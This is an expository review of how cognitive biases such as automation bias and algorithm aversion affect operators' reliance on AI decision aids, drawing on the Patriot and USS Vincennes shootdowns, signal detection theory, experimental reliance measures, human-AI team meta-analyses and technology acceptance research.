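# How cognitive biases and attitudes to risk shape operators' use of AI decision-support tools

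## How operators can go wrong with AI advice

A decision-support tool, or aid, is software that recommends, ranks or classifies but leaves the decision to a person, called the operator. Doctors, pilots and soldiers all use such tools. Because the operator decides, the quality of the decisions depends on more than the software's accuracy. An operator may accept a wrong recommendation or reject a correct one. Researchers have studied both errors since the 1990s, along with why people choose to use an aid and whether having one leads them to take bigger risks.

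The US military's Maven Smart System is a current example. It combines computer vision, machine learning and data from many sources to help staff identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with twenty people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. Citing Manson, the paper adds that in the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders within minutes instead of hours or days. Israel and Ukraine field similar tools. Commanders still make the decisions, but the speed figures don't show how often they reject a proposed target or how often they should have.

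In a typical medical case, software marks a patch of tissue on a mammogram as suspicious, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The radiologist can check the mark against the image itself, which is an important advantage over a missile crew, who often have very little evidence of their own.

### Four outcomes of a recommendation

A recommendation can be correct or wrong, and the operator can follow or reject it.

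| | Operator follows | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | Good decision | Error: the operator discards good advice |
| Recommendation wrong | Error: the operator adopts the tool's mistake | The operator catches the mistake |

Operators in the bottom right cell can still make a wrong decision, because when there are more than two possible answers, they can reject one wrong answer and choose another.

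Most of the field's terms fit into this table. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when software marks healthy tissue and a radiologist orders a biopsy she would not otherwise have ordered. An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no alert. It belongs in the same cell as a commission error if silence counts as advice, since a tool that gives no alert for a tumour has in effect recommended doing nothing. Automation bias is the tendency behind both errors to favour the machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. Algorithm aversion, which belongs in the top right cell, is rejecting an algorithm's advice when that advice is at least as good as the alternative.

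A single case in an error cell does not prove over-reliance or under-reliance. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an operator working alone is right in 80. If she always follows the aid, she gets 90 right and accepts its ten mistakes. If she has no way of telling which ten are wrong, it would be unfair to call her biased. If she instead grows wary and overrules the aid in 20 cases picked more or less at random, she rejects about 18 correct answers, corrects about 2 wrong ones, and ends with about 74 right, which is worse than she or the aid would have done alone. To beat 90, she has to overrule the aid mostly where it is wrong. This requires calibrated reliance, which rises and falls with the tool's actual accuracy in the case at hand. Over-reliance means following the tool more than its accuracy and the operator's own evidence justify, and under-reliance means following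 it less than they justify.

Reliance here means the behaviour of letting the tool's output determine one's decision. Trust is an attitude, and an operator can rely on a tool without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. An operator with sixty seconds and no other information may follow a tool he doubts, while a colleague who trusts it may check every output because the procedure requires it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did, though researchers use both.

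The terms automation bias and algorithm aversion come from two bodies of research that developed largely separately. Automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied crews in highly automated cockpits and described how people can use an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for other information. Medical researchers later took up the idea. Algorithm aversion comes from research on forecasting and advice-taking, where a person typically makes an estimate, sees the estimate of an adviser or a statistical model, and may then revise their own. In cockpit studies, researchers usually let the automation fail to see whether the crew notices, whereas in forecasting studies they usually offer people a decent model to see whether they use it. This difference in study design probably explains some of the disagreement over which error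 is more common.

### Patriot, 2003

Two air-defence cases are now the standard examples of the two errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot, whose crews tended to rely on the machine, with the US Navy's AEGIS, whose crews tended to rely on human judgement. Both systems track objects by radar, help to classify them and guide missiles against them. The official inquiries only partly support the contrast between the crews.

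In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Strictly, only the semi-automatic mode is decision support. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for the Army over more than 35 years and led its internal study of operator vigilance after the 2003 shootings, so he knows the case well but is not an independent source.

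On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, a radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers with a code, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, within their rules of engagement.

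This is a commission error as the table defines it, and the inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But firing doctrine and training were only one of eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the Patriot crew had little information about the wider airspace. The classification criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister, told Parliament that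 the incident had no single cause.

By the definition above, whether the crew over-relied on the system depends on what evidence they had of their own, and they had almost none. The clearer failure was made earlier by the people who gave them a minute to decide and a symbol to go by, and who got them used to believing it.

The second shooting fits the table even less well, because nobody weighed a recommendation to fire and accepted it. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a further check before any launch, so they had units keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track on 2 April. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the units should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order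 amounted to permission to fire, and a missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Trust in the system had, if anything, fallen since March, but the system could still fire without a further human decision once the launchers were ready.

Accounts differ on what the mistake was. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database that summarises Central Command's findings, the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and headquarters then labelled its flight path a missile track. Hawley argues that the track did not come from a real missile, and that the interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for one with its own seeker. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley attributes the board's recommendation to hindsight bias and thinks the crews in both cases did what the Army had taught them.

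The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also did not settle on a single cause, noting that there was often too little data to identify one. It named three shortfalls, which were very poor IFF performance, weak information sharing between air-defence systems, and an operating philosophy suited to a different war. The protocol was largely automatic, which makes sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly to 1 enemy. The base rate of enemy targets, meaning their share of all cases before any evidence about a particular one, was therefore very low. With so many friendly aircraft for each enemy target, even a very small chance of misidentifying a friendly aircraft will sooner or later lead to one being fired on.

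In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) attributes automation bias to Patriot operators but warns against blaming them too much. Two of eleven engagements by US units hit friendly aircraft. Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks, but this was never included in operator training. Early success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 had also contributed to a culture of, in a phrase Hawley quotes, "trusting the system without question". According to a 2003 Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers' skills at tracking everything else in the air had atrophied because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for twelve years.

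After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get approval first, so in his view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so how much harm the restriction could have caused remained unknown.

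### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai with about 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the incident in their 2026 paper as their example of harm from algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's AEGIS system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. The 2024 brief they cite for this is more careful, saying that the crew did not seem to recognise the information.

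On the official account, AEGIS did not identify the Iran Air flight as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that the system collected accurate data. The ship's recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a code of the kind civilian flights use. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in his endorsement of the inquiry, wrote that AEGIS was "never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this was a matter for human judgement.

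The F-14 label came from the crew. Early in the flight, an operator's IFF console picked up a single reply carrying a military code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. The Airbus was not sending that code. He had aimed the console's query at the area around Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared, and the query zone did not follow the airliner unless someone moved it by hand. The console may well have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner was still entered into the system as an F-14. This part looks more like the other error, in which a person takes a misleading machine reading at face value.

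A petty officer reported over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although his own readout would have shown it climbing steadily. Medical experts consulted by the investigators suggested that this was "scenario fulfilment", in which people already sure of an attack disregard data that do not fit. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him. One officer testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and his large screens could not display altitude in real time. The decision to fire came seven minutes and five seconds after the aircraft was first detected.

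The two senior officers who endorsed the findings disagreed about how much this mattered. The head of Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The chairman thought it unlikely that any one item would have decided the outcome. He held that even without the F-14 label, the captain would have faced an unidentified, presumably hostile aircraft that did not answer warnings. *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the inquiry dismissed Iran's charge that the United States had fired deliberately. The United States was investigating its own ship, however, and the chairman's endorsement put the principal responsibility on Iran.

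The case belongs near the top right of the table because correct information was available and the crew acted against it. Calling it algorithm aversion would also require some sign that they doubted the machine, but according to the official account they trusted one another and did not look at what it showed. The evidence that the Navy taught its crews to be sceptical of AEGIS is also weaker than it appears, because the training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote for it dates from 1991, three years after the shooting.

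### Why a human decision-maker is not enough

A common answer to worries about AI in weapons or hospitals is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each action. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that this gives a false sense of security, and both cases support her argument. People were involved between detection and launch when the Tornado and the Airbus were shot down. To catch a tool's error, a person needs evidence from another source, and the time and inclination to use it. The Patriot crew lacked such evidence, and the Vincennes crew did not look at the evidence on their consoles.

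More human control is not always safer. Kahn gives the example of catapult launches from aircraft carriers, where the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer handles the launch better and correcting by hand makes a crash more likely.

Her remedy relies on organisation. Armed forces control their people's training and procedures in a way few civilian employers can, so they could manage these errors better than most. Hawley is less hopeful, because although US rules have long required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot, in his experience developers and users declare that requirement met when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console. He writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. People monitor badly when long quiet periods are followed by a minute of intense activity, and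 he admits that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for that job.

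## How reliance on AI advice is measured and judged

Researchers need to know how much reliance on an aid would have been right before they can say that an operator relied on it too much or too little. The right amount depends on how accurate the aid is, how common the target is, what else the operator knows and how serious each kind of mistake is. Researchers usually judge reliance against a standard from signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for analysing decisions under uncertainty that combines these factors.

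### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory deals with cases in which a target is either present or absent and the evidence is noisy. For example, a radiologist reading a mammogram judges how suspicious a patch of tissue looks. Tumours look more suspicious than healthy tissue on average, but some healthy tissue looks worse than some tumours, so she can't separate them perfectly. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If her d′ is zero, she is guessing. Her threshold is the level of suspicion above which she calls the woman back for tests. If she lowers it, she catches more tumours but also recalls more healthy women.

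Researchers estimate both quantities from two rates. The hit rate is the share of real targets that a person or an aid flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets flagged by mistake. To calculate d′, researchers convert each rate to a position on the normal curve and subtract the false-alarm value from the hit value. An aid with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has a d′ of about 2.6. The hit rate alone would be misleading, since anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything. So a radiologist who finds more tumours with an aid may only have become more willing to report them, rather than better at telling tumours from healthy tissue.

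### What an alert is worth

Suppose, to invent an example, that 5% of the aircraft approaching an air-defence battery are hostile. The aid gives a "hostile" alert for 90% of the hostile aircraft and for 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 aircraft, the results would look like this:

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alert | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

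The aid classifies 90% of all aircraft correctly, but only 45 of its 140 alerts (about 32%) are correct. When it gives no alert, it is correct more than 99% of the time.

The same calculation is easier to extend in odds form:

*odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the aid × likelihood ratio of the operator's own evidence*

A likelihood ratio measures how many times as often a piece of evidence appears with hostile aircraft as with others. For an alert, it is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which gives 9 here. The prior odds that an aircraft is hostile are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 9 gives odds of 9 to 19 after an alert, the same 32%. If the officer in charge also sees a flight path that is four times as common among hostile aircraft as among others, the odds rise to 36 to 19, or about 65%.

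Whether the officer should fire depends on how bad each error would be. Suppose letting a hostile aircraft through counts as a loss of 1, a wrongful strike as a loss of 3, and a correct decision as 0. If *p* is the probability that the aircraft is hostile, holding fire has an expected loss of *p* and firing has an expected loss of 3(1 − *p*). The two are equal at 75%, so at 65% he should hold fire, even though the aircraft is more likely hostile than not. If it does turn out to be hostile, he will have rejected a correct recommendation, and someone who knows only that may well call it algorithm aversion, even though holding fire was the right decision on the evidence he had.

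The operator should still take the alert into account. Without an aid, he should fire only if his own evidence has a likelihood ratio above 57. That threshold falls to about 6.3 after an alert and rises to 513 after silence. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) derives the general rule. An operator who uses an aid well has a lower threshold after an alert than after silence, and the proper ratio between the two depends only on the aid's hit and false-alarm rates. The consequences of errors and the base rate move both thresholds by the same factor.

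The ratios can be multiplied only if the officer's evidence is independent of the aid's, meaning that their mistakes are unrelated both among hostile aircraft and among the rest. If the aid has already used the flight path to classify the aircraft, he is counting the same evidence twice, and the true figure may be close to 32%. Evidence can also be weaker than it looks. In 2003 the Patriot crew also had the Tornado's missing IFF reply as evidence, but a missing reply has a likelihood ratio near 1 if friendly aircraft often fail to answer.

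In real operations people rarely know these numbers exactly, and the relative seriousness of the two mistakes is partly a moral judgement. The calculation is still a useful check on careless claims of bias, because anyone who does it has to state their assumptions.

Some aids can add little to a person's performance. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible sensitivity (d′) of a person using an aid that only gives or withholds an alert. If the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1 alone, together they can reach about 1.3. If the aid's d′ is only 0.5, they can reach about 1.08. If the aid's d′ is 2, they can reach about 2.06, so the person hardly helps. People can easily lose more than these gains by giving the aid too much or too little weight. A person who trusts a weak aid too much may do worse than they would alone, and one who trusts a strong aid too little will do worse than the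 aid alone.

In laboratory tasks built on this theory, people mostly rely too little on the aid. They move their threshold after an alert, but less than they should, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". One exception in Meyer and Kuchar's review is an experiment in which participants listened for a faint sound while a visual cue signalled when it was likely. When the cue was highly accurate, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, although it was still the better evidence. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), the 127 participants always got less out of a diagnostic aid than an ideal user would have. They fell furthest short when they needed the aid most, which was when it was most reliable and when their own task was hardest.

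### What participants need to know

In the aircraft example, an officer who assumed that half of all approaching aircraft were hostile would put the probability at 97% after the same alert and flight path, and he would fire. His reasoning would be sound, and his only error would be the starting figure. Experimenters often leave participants in the same position. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can attribute a poor decision to bias only if the participant had enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best answer. Participants need to know the possible states and actions and how the researchers will score them. They also need either the probability itself or a base rate and some way to learn how well the advice matches the truth. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent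 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 met the standard in at least one condition.

Hullman and colleagues use an imaginary study to show how a finding of over-reliance can be unfounded. Participants decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. They know that the model is 80% accurate and see its confidence in each prediction, but they aren't told how common delays are and get no feedback. Those who also see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But even a rational participant could not have worked out the probability of a delay, so there is no correct level of reliance to compare participants with. Hullman and colleagues also object to scoring people by how things turned out, because someone who takes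 an umbrella when the forecast is bad has decided well even if it stays dry.

Not every study needs to meet this demanding standard. Real radiologists may also be unsure of the base rate, and a hospital can count how many wrong recommendations they accept without settling whether accepting them was irrational. But the hospital can't tell from the count whether the radiologists or their briefing was at fault, and the remedies are different.

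### Experiments that ask for an answer first

Researchers commonly measure reliance by asking participants for an answer, showing them the AI's advice and then letting them answer again. Kahn and colleagues used this method to compare West Point cadets with the general public. The simplest measure is the switching rate, the share of trials in which participants change their first answer after seeing the advice. It is most informative when researchers count only the trials in which the advice differed from the first answer, because participants have no reason to switch when the advice agrees with them.

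When people estimate a number, researchers measure their reliance on advice with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 45 has moved 5 out of a possible 20, a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. The best weight depends on how accurate the person and the aid are. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, it is 0.5 when they are equally accurate and 0.8 when the aid's errors are typically half as large as the person's. Researchers therefore need to compare the accuracy of the person and the aid before they treat a low weight as evidence of aversion.

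Even when a researcher knows how accurate the operator and the aid are, the switching rate can support opposite conclusions. Suppose again that the aid is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the operator in 80, and that their mistakes are independent. They will both be right in 72 cases, both be wrong in 2, and disagree in the other 26, with the aid right in 18 of those and the operator in 8. If she goes with the aid in 20 of the 26, more or less at random, she ends up with about 88 right. This looks like over-reliance because she has accepted about 6 of the 8 mistakes she had originally avoided, but it also looks like under-reliance because she would have scored 90 by always following the aid.

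In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out the same contradiction in published work. In several experiments, people with an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they used it too little, but the experimenters attributed most of the loss to people accepting its mistakes. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own, and compare it with the rate for an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. If nothing in the 26 cases indicates who is right, the ideal rate is 100%, and the operator's 77% is under-reliance. If the cases contain enough clues for an ideal decision-maker to tell who is right every time, the ideal rate is 18 in 26, or 69%, and the same 77% is over-reliance.

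They then divide the loss into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. If the 26 cases do contain perfect clues, an ideal decision-maker would get 98 right, or 96 if required to follow the aid exactly 20 times. The operator scored 88, so she lost 2 points because of how often she followed the aid and 8 because she chose the wrong cases.

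Guo and colleagues re-examined a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the US law-school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more than they should have, but found that this did little harm to their performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so making people warier would not have helped much. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions. An experiment like that can't show whether people add anything useful. It is hard to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker would do when each case is a unique text. The main method that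 Guo and colleagues used tends to overstate this, though they report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them advice may change the reliance that the researcher wants to measure. People may defend an answer they have committed to, or change it just because they had to look again, so careful experimenters include trials with a second look and no advice. The procedure also differs from many real tools, which show their output before the operator has formed a view.

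### Experiments that show the advice at once

Showing the advice from the start is closer to how people use such tools, and it allows for anchoring, in which a judgement shifts towards a value or answer seen beforehand. But researchers then do not know what the participant would have answered alone. An operator who agrees with a correct recommendation may have followed it or may have reached the same view independently, so researchers need a comparison without the aid to see its influence.

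*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) compares decisions made with and without an aid in a simulated air traffic control task, in which participants looked for conflicts between aircraft. Participants were more accurate with the aid than without it when its advice was correct, but made more errors when it was wrong. When they resisted wrong advice, they took longer than on matching decisions without an aid. An aid that was right 95% of the time influenced choices more than one that was right 75% of the time, as it should.

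Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see the AI's estimate before or after giving their own answer. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's estimate along with the question and others answered first, and the researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion should be re-examined, because the best attainable scores also differed between the two groups.

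For aids that give alerts, researchers separately measure how often operators act when there is an alert and how often they refrain from acting when there is none. Human-factors researchers call the first rate "compliance" and the second "reliance", although "reliance" here covers both. The distinction matters because operators may be right to trust an aid's silence but doubt its alerts, as in the aircraft example. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from earlier experiments and found that the more often alerts were right, the more often people acted on them without checking. The same was true of silence. So on average people respond to an aid's quality, although this doesn't show that they respond enough. The two rates are not fully independent. Schuler describes an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which an aid's misses affected what people did when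 it was silent, while false alarms affected what they did both when it was silent and when it gave an alert.

Operators sometimes have a third choice, to check the raw data before deciding. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, which Schuler also reviews, many participants ignored alerts from an aid that was often wrong when they had no way to check, but far fewer alerts went ignored when checking was possible. A test without access to the raw data will therefore overstate how often operators ignore alerts in a real system that provides it. The test may also fail to show whether operators would check the data if they could.

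To test whether operators catch an aid's mistakes, experimenters deliberately insert wrong recommendations, called planted errors. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 adults, recruited around a Canadian university, look for naval mines in sonar images. The aid was right in 83% of trials in both of two blocks, but it gave 6 false alarms and 11 misses in 100 trials in one block, and 12 false alarms and 5 misses in the other. Participants using the aid were right about 81% and 82% of the time, respectively. Without it, after some practice, they had been right 84% of the time. On average, people and aid together did no better than either alone, and only the planted errors show which of the aid's mistakes participants failed to catch.

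*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that participants' sensitivity was highest when the aid marked images correctly, lower when there was no aid and lowest when the aid was wrong. An average over all trials would not show the benefit and the harm separately. How much harm an aid does in practice depends on how often it is wrong there, which experimenters cannot infer from the errors they planted.

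Experimenters who plant errors also make both targets and errors far more common than they are in practice, so that they can collect enough observations. Half of the sonar images in the mine experiment contained a mine. If half of all aircraft were hostile in the earlier example, an alert would be right 90% of the time instead of 32%, and an officer who learned to trust it in the laboratory would trust it too much at the battery. Frequent errors also teach participants to expect them. A test with realistic rates avoids both problems but needs very many trials to show how operators respond to an error.

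### Labels and choices

To test whether people treat machines differently, researchers can give everyone the same advice and tell some that it comes from a person and others that it comes from an AI. Any difference in how often the two groups switch their answers then comes from the label. Kahn and colleagues did this, and also described the adviser in ways meant to inspire more or less confidence. The design can show a preference for people or for machines, but not whether the preference is wrong. Participants who know nothing about the adviser's accuracy have to guess it from the label, and a belief that human analysts are more reliable at this task might be reasonable. Equal switching rates also don't show that people used the advice well, because they may have followed both advisers too much.

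In a choice experiment, people decide whether to use an algorithm. They might bet their pay on their own forecasts or on the model's, sometimes after seeing the model make mistakes. This is a good way to study why people adopt or reject a tool, because the choice has consequences and the researcher can check which option would have paid more. But people usually choose once for a whole series of cases, so the experiment doesn't measure whether those who chose the model would have sensibly overruled it in a few cases, or whether those who rejected it would have found it useful as a second opinion.

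### Replicas and field records

Students answering questions online have little in common with a missile crew, so some researchers build replicas of real interfaces and recruit people who do the job, as one Israeli team has done with a military targeting display. These participants bring their training and habits, and the researchers can add time pressure and competing tasks while controlling which recommendations are wrong. Such studies are expensive and usually small, and participants know that nobody will die from their mistakes. A replica may also make different errors from the real system, even if it looks realistic, because the accuracy figures of military systems are often secret. Knocton and colleagues, for example, note that the parameters of operational mine-detection systems cannot be released publicly.

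Field records show what operators did with a real tool under real pressure, and over a long enough period they can reveal habits that no short experiment would. They rarely include the operator's view before the advice arrived. They may also lack the correct answer, more often for some decisions than for others. If a radiologist recalls a woman, a biopsy can show whether the mark on the image was a tumour, but if the radiologist dismisses the mark, she may not find out for years, or ever. Accident reports have a similar slant, because investigators study the launches that killed friendly crews much more closely than the occasions on which someone correctly held fire. A record of accepted recommendations can't be used to estimate over-reliance unless someone also finds out which ones were wrong.

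### Do people and AI do better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people working with the AI. The paper expresses the differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

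People with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If only accuracy mattered, it would on average have been better to use the stronger of the two alone. But law or ethics may require a person to decide, and then the relevant comparison is with people alone.

The average combines two opposite results. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro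 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. This fits the figures, but they did not test it directly.

Results also differed by type of task. Decisions between fixed options, about 85% of the results, showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks such as writing or making images showed a gain of 0.19 that could have been due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. The experiments varied so much that the overall average is a poor guide to how any particular tool will perform, and the tasks researchers chose to study may not resemble real work.

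The figures also do not show whether people mostly over-rely or under-rely on AI. A human-AI team that scores below the AI alone would have done better by always following the AI's advice, so in one sense it under-relied. But people can produce the same shortfall by rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice, and an average score cannot distinguish the two cases.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for, read and code newer experiments on generative AI. The agents' search produced 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. The pattern was the same. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had measured the AI alone. Unlike in the 2024 analysis, explanations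 were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The agreement between the two analyses is encouraging, but both come from the same team, whose own checks of the agents' work covered only 30 papers at each stage. The team also excluded rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so the update provides little evidence about many alarm systems and older classifiers.

The more serious challenge is that the original experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants did about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Only 10 of the papers included feedback. In those, people with an AI did slightly better than whichever of the two was better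 alone (0.12), whereas without feedback they did slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when participants saw explanations (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without), although the 0.30 figure rests on only 24 results.

Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what people and AI can do together. They may be right, but none of the 74 papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Operators outside the laboratory often work without quick feedback. A radiologist may wait years to learn of a missed tumour, and a missile crew may fire once in a career or never. For jobs like these, an experiment without feedback may be more realistic, although it should still give operators their normal training and practice.

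### Why trust questionnaires predict behaviour imperfectly

Asking people how much they trust an aid is easier than using any of these designs, and their answers are somewhat informative. In Loft's air traffic experiment, people trusted the more reliable aid more, and those who reported more trust tended to base their decisions more directly on its advice. The mine-detection experiment shows that trust ratings can fail to reflect how people use an aid. Knocton and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the blocks with more and fewer false alarms. Yet participants who did not know about the change became more willing to report a mine when the aid gave more false alarms. Those told about the false-alarm rate trusted the aid more, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects.

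One reason is that operators usually rate the aid as a whole on a questionnaire but have to decide about one case at a time. In the aircraft example, a well-informed officer should doubt most alerts but trust the aid nearly every time it gives none. If he has to give it a single rating out of seven, he may choose one near the middle. A colleague who has no idea which of the aid's outputs to believe may give the same rating, even though the two would make different decisions.

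Operators weigh their trust in an aid against their confidence in themselves. Someone who trusts an aid moderately may follow it constantly if she doubts her own ability, or ignore it if she is confident. Researchers therefore often ask about self-confidence as well as trust, and it helps to measure actual ability too. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, participants sorted good products from faulty ones first on their own, then with an alarm system. Researchers can use such a baseline to tell whether a confident operator who overrules the aid has good reason to.

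## Why people take up a new tool or leave it unused

The measures in the previous section apply to people who consult an aid, but many people never do. Adoption means using a tool at all, and it can be high while reliance on the tool's advice is low, or the reverse.

Suppose two hospital departments buy the same software for reading chest X-rays. In the first, every doctor runs it on every scan because the hospital requires it, but they side with it in only 10% of the cases where it disagrees with them. In the second, a fifth of the doctors use it, and they side with it in 95% of disagreements. Doctors in the first department may be rejecting good advice, and users in the second may be accepting nearly all of the software's mistakes. A manager going by login records would miss either problem and call the first department a success and the second a failure.

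Some tools leave the operator no choice about adoption. If software automatically marks every mammogram, the radiologist can decide only how much to rely on the marks. At the other extreme, a staff officer can choose whether to open a chatbot in another window.

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) argues that too little trust leaves capable systems unused, and too much leads people to over-rely on weak ones. But the doctors in the first department use software whose output they mostly ignore, so something other than trust must also affect adoption.

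### The technology acceptance model and UTAUT

Most research on adoption comes from information systems, the study of how organisations use computers. The field's best-known theory is the technology acceptance model, which Davis (1989) set out in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. According to *Technology Acceptance Model* (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023), people's beliefs about how useful a system is and how easy it is to use determine whether they intend to use it, and this intention predicts whether they accept it. "Useful" here means that a person expects the system to improve their performance at work.

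Davis wrote six questions about each belief and tested them in two studies with 152 users and four programs. Usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they currently used a program, and ease of use correlated at 0.45. Usefulness therefore shared about 40% of its variation with reported use, and ease of use about 20%. People will apparently put up with an awkward program if it helps them. Davis's analysis also suggested that ease of use encourages use partly by making a program seem more useful.

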